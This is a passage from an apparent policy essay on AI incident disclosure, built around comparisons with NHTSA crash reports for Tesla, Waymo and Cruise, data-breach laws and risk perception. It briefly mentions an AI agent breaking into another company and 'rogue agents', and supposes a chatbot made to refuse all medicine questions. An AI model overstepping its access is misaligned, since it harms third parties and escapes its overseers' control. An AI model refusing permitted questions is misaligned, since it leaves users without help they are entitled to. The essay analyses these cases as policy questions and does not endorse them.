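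Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's safeguards comes from OpenAI. Its August report disclosed the alert on 27 June and the decision to carry on, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for facts like these. Even a suit that targets only the company's conduct can lead other companies to disclose less. A court or regulator could reduce this effect by giving smaller penalties to companies that report fully and early, and by saying publicly that it does so.

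Much of the anger in Australia was about delay. Kwon apologised for OpenAI's response as well as for the access, and the company would have faced less criticism if it had given notice in August. That gives companies a reason to report early, but only if they expect the incident to come to light anyway. That was likely at Hugging Face and much less likely in Australia, where the government learned of the access from OpenAI's own email.

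A developer that finds a similar access in its logs next year will know that nobody else has noticed, and that OpenAI's email led to a parliamentary inquiry and two public apologies. By the earlier calculation, a developer benefits from silence when discovery is unlikely, so this one would keep quiet, or would not search at all and save $500,000 a day. Treating companies that come forward more leniently would help encourage disclosure, but getting them to search would require a duty to do so and an outside auditor who can check the logs.

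## What disclosure changes

A duty to search the logs would uncover more incidents, but that would not necessarily make anyone safer. Reporting rules for frontier AI are too new to provide much evidence either way. Automated cars have a longer record, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report their crashes since 2021.

### Crash reports for automated cars

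NHTSA's order covers two kinds of technology. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls steering and speed while a human watches the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) currently requires a company to report a crash within five days if either kind of system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the company must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and most less serious crashes go into a monthly report. Because of the 30-second rule, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the driver took over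 just before impact.

The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice can be a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint, even if the company hasn't verified it. A similar rule for chatbots would be much stricter than California's AI law, since the reporting period would arguably start when a complaint arrived, even if nobody at the company had read it. The crash rule's penalties are also larger, at up to $27,874 a day for each violation and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

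NHTSA's first release of data collected under the order, in June 2022, listed 367 crashes with driver assistance and 130 with automated driving systems (WHDH, *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts*). The agency's analysts later counted 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025 (Wiacek 2026, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*; Espeland 2026). The agency now expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates.

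Most of these crashes would previously have been hard to find. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), manufacturers already sent the agency quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but only when someone claimed a defect was to blame, and the reports did not identify which cars had automation.

It is harder to tell whether the order has made the roads safer. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations, and the agency can require a recall if it finds a defect. But the order applied nationwide at once, while the technology was changing quickly, so researchers have no comparable group of American companies that didn't have to report.

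### Which crash rates can be calculated

Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars travel, though NHTSA says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison.

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study that used this mileage to calculate a crash rate. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the 2021–2024 data, along with events that were not really crashes or did not happen on public roads. That left 736 crashes with automation engaged. Because minor scrapes rarely appear in the records of human drivers, the researchers then kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about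 22% of the total.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would report, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same cities, who would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Deciding what a reasonable person would report takes judgement, so the percentages could shift under a different standard. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, which may make them look safer than they are.

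Using the same method, the researchers found 50 crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. They did not have either company's mileage, so they could not tell whether either was safer than Waymo or more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

Changes in reporting rules make trends harder to follow. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a minor bump in which another vehicle hits an automated car and causes $1,000 or less in damage. The narrower rule could therefore explain some of the fall in reported crashes per mile between 2024 and 2025, described earlier.

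### Tesla's redactions and late reports

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

For most of a year, Tesla redacted the written account of every robotaxi crash it reported, while all its competitors published theirs. Tesla argued that disclosure would harm it financially because rivals could use the accounts to judge its progress. It released all 17 accounts in May 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces them.

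Many of the disclosures helped Tesla. In seven of the crashes, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward. In more worrying cases, the software drove into a metal chain and backed into an electricity pole, and twice a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. Anyone who had assumed the worst about Tesla's silence, or that other drivers were always to blame, would have been partly wrong.

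Tesla has still withheld details of some fatal crashes involving driver assistance. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that were stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla redacted. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported more cases from the federal records. From such records, the public can learn that somebody died with the system engaged, but not whether the system contributed to the death.

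Tesla has also filed reports late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that arrived "several months or more" after the crashes, although they were due at the time within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to the company, lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. In the letter, NHTSA also asks about crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims and that Tesla might never have reported.

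A reporting duty therefore needs somebody to check the reports. NHTSA can compare them with police records, news stories and complaints from owners. A regulator of chatbots would have far fewer sources to check against, because police don't record harms such as a wrong dose of medicine.

### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

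Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and showed them a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had wanted the video to "speak for itself" and that poor internet connections had interfered with some of the showings. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to another California regulator. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. That December its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

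Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Losing its permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. The state's frontier AI law has no equivalent sanction, since developers don't need a permit to release a model.

The missing facts were also very unlikely to stay hidden, because police had attended the crash, the victim had survived, and Cruise's own video showed what had happened. The case is good evidence that regulators will punish an incomplete report about a conspicuous accident, but not that they would catch one about an injury nobody else had noticed.

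### Studies of other disclosure duties

Laws requiring companies to notify people about data breaches are a useful comparison because American states adopted them at different times. Researchers could therefore compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, this amounts to about a 2% reduction in identity theft overall.

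The result is fragile. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that an earlier version of the study found "no statistically significant effect". Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Someone notified of a breach may check her bank statements, find a fraud she would have missed and complain, so a law could increase complaints while reducing theft.

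An average can also hide differences between laws. Aniket Kesari's later research, described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, distinguishes laws by who can enforce the duty to notify, whether companies must also tell regulators, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone.

Publicity had a much larger effect in workplace safety. In 2009, the federal safety agency OSHA began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared the areas around workplaces just above the cutoff with the areas around those just below it. The two groups of workplaces had similar violations, but mostly only the first group got press releases. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. Johnson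 estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect.

In mining, a 2010 law required companies listed on American stock markets to include their mines' safety records in financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that injuries at these mines fell by about 13% relative to mines whose owners did not have to do this. The law made investors and executives more likely to see the records.

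A famous finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduce food poisoning has not held up. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades appeared, and that admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI incidents, because incidents will usually fall after a bad year, whether or not a law is passed.

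Together, these studies suggest that disclosure can reduce harm when companies know how to improve and care who sees the disclosures. An employer can fit a guard to a machine, but an AI developer may not know how to prevent a rare wrong answer.

Investors alone are unlikely to put much pressure on companies. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when it announced a privacy breach. Alphabet lost much more in February 2023, about $100 billion in market value in a day, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. But Microsoft had announced a rival AI search product the day before, and investors may have worried more about Alphabet losing customers to it than about the error.

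### How publicity distorts rare risks

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in 1973. It works well for everyday events but less well for events people know mainly from the news.

Combs and Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, but the papers printed about three times as many articles about murders as about diseases. Combs and Slovic then compared the coverage with people's estimates of how many Americans died from each cause. The causes whose death tolls people overestimated tended to get the most coverage. The researchers pointed out that this does not prove that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what already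 interests their readers.

Some small accidents have very large effects. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) called this the social amplification of risk. In their account, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of an event, and each can make it seem more or less alarming. The public's response can then lead to lost sales, lawsuits and new laws. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a sign of worse to come.

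The same process can make a risk seem smaller. Familiar, scattered harms such as smoking and radon gas in homes have killed far more people than nuclear accidents but caused much less alarm, and the same pattern applies to wrong doses from chatbots. An agent that breaks into another company is more like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because people will ask what a more capable agent might do. That is a reasonable question, but a government that set its priorities by news coverage would spend heavily on rogue agents and hardly anything on wrong doses.

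Avoiding a publicised risk can also be dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because people drove instead of flying. The IIHS figures suggest that if a widely reported crash persuaded Waymo's passengers to drive themselves, those passengers would have about three times as many crashes.

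People may also blame a whole technology for one product's failure. In experiments by Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), participants read about a mistake in a government service, such as a miscalculated benefit. They were more likely to expect another state's algorithm to fail after an algorithm's mistake than to expect another official to fail after a human's. A careful AI company could therefore lose trust because of a rival's incident, so the industry has reason to want both fewer accidents and fewer reports of them.

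### Why careful companies can look worse

Suppose one chatbot harms 50 people a week, and its developer finds and reports 80% of the cases. A rival chatbot harms 100 people a week, but its developer finds and reports only 5%. The public sees 40 cases from the first and five from the second, so the first looks eight times as dangerous even though it harms half as many people.

Tesla accounted for 273 of the 367 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first release of crash data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because it learns of more of them. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. Tesla's cars may also have crashed more often or covered more miles with the system engaged. The reports alone don't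 show how much each of these factors contributed.

Tesla publishes its own safety statistics, but outsiders dispute them. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about what it called "serious statistical problems" in the company's figures. Tesla does not have to report its mileage to the regulator, so the public has no official rate to compare with Tesla's statistics.

A regulator could make the comparison fairer by publishing, beside each count, how much the product is used and how thoroughly its developer searches for incidents. For the chatbots, it might state that the first developer reviewed a million conversations about medicines and the second reviewed 10,000. It could also check the same number of randomly chosen conversations from each product to estimate how often each chatbot gives a wrong dose, without relying on the developers' own searches.

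Publishing even accurate figures can lead people to improve the figures without reducing harm. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons' patients in the early 1990s. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons and hospitals then operated on healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. A chatbot developer could similarly reduce its reported wrong doses by having the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines. If its users then asked a less careful chatbot, more people could be harmed.

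### Objections to disclosure

Publishing the details of an incident could help somebody repeat it. Arora and colleagues (2010) found that a software company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once a flaw in its product was public, but criminals can read about the flaw too. That risk is a reason to delay publishing the technical details, as security researchers often do, but it doesn't justify hiding that an incident occurred.

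Details in a report can cause harm even when no one intends to misuse them. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) combined studies of news coverage and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the month or two after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. An incident database that covers chatbots and suicide should therefore leave out the method, since readers rarely need it to understand how the chatbot failed.

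Another objection is that a broad duty to report will produce too many trivial reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that vague or overly broad requirements can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm a system with poor data. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and keeping reports of lesser harms voluntary.

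NHTSA's experience partly supports them. The agency found that duplicate reports did little to help investigations and sometimes caused confusion. It also dropped its one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, because companies had to keep staff available on weekends while the agency often did not follow up for several days. In May 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses, saying this would increase the burden on companies.

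But the order also shows that thousands of reports can be affordable. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that together they cost the industry about $2.4 million a year in labour, or about $23,000 for each of the 106 companies covered. The agency also has a sensible filter for minor crashes. Even when the damage is slight, a company must report the crash if its automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, since those crashes are more likely to reveal a fault in the car. The dose threshold suggested earlier for chatbots would work the same way.

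Under the approach Gailmard and colleagues recommend, reporting would probably be voluntary for most of the medical chatbot's 5,200 injuries. That would be reasonable for a new reporting system with few staff, but companies have little reason to volunteer such cases, so it would be useful to also require a monthly total for each known fault.

Disclosure can also become a substitute for fixing the problem. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, so their guesses were worse than without disclosure. A developer that lists "may give incorrect medical information" among its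 product's limitations might feel less obliged to check the doses the product recommends.

Warnings to customers are especially likely to be a poor substitute for action. In a 2016 RAND survey, only 11% of people who had received a data-breach notice stopped dealing with the company. A general warning about a chatbot is even less useful, because patients still have to guess which answers are wrong.

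A regulator can do more with incident reports if it has the power to act on them. NHTSA can investigate a pattern of crashes and require a recall. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive reports from frontier developers, but the state's frontier AI law does not let it order a developer to withdraw a model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing agencies could address some of the risks an AI reporting system uncovered.
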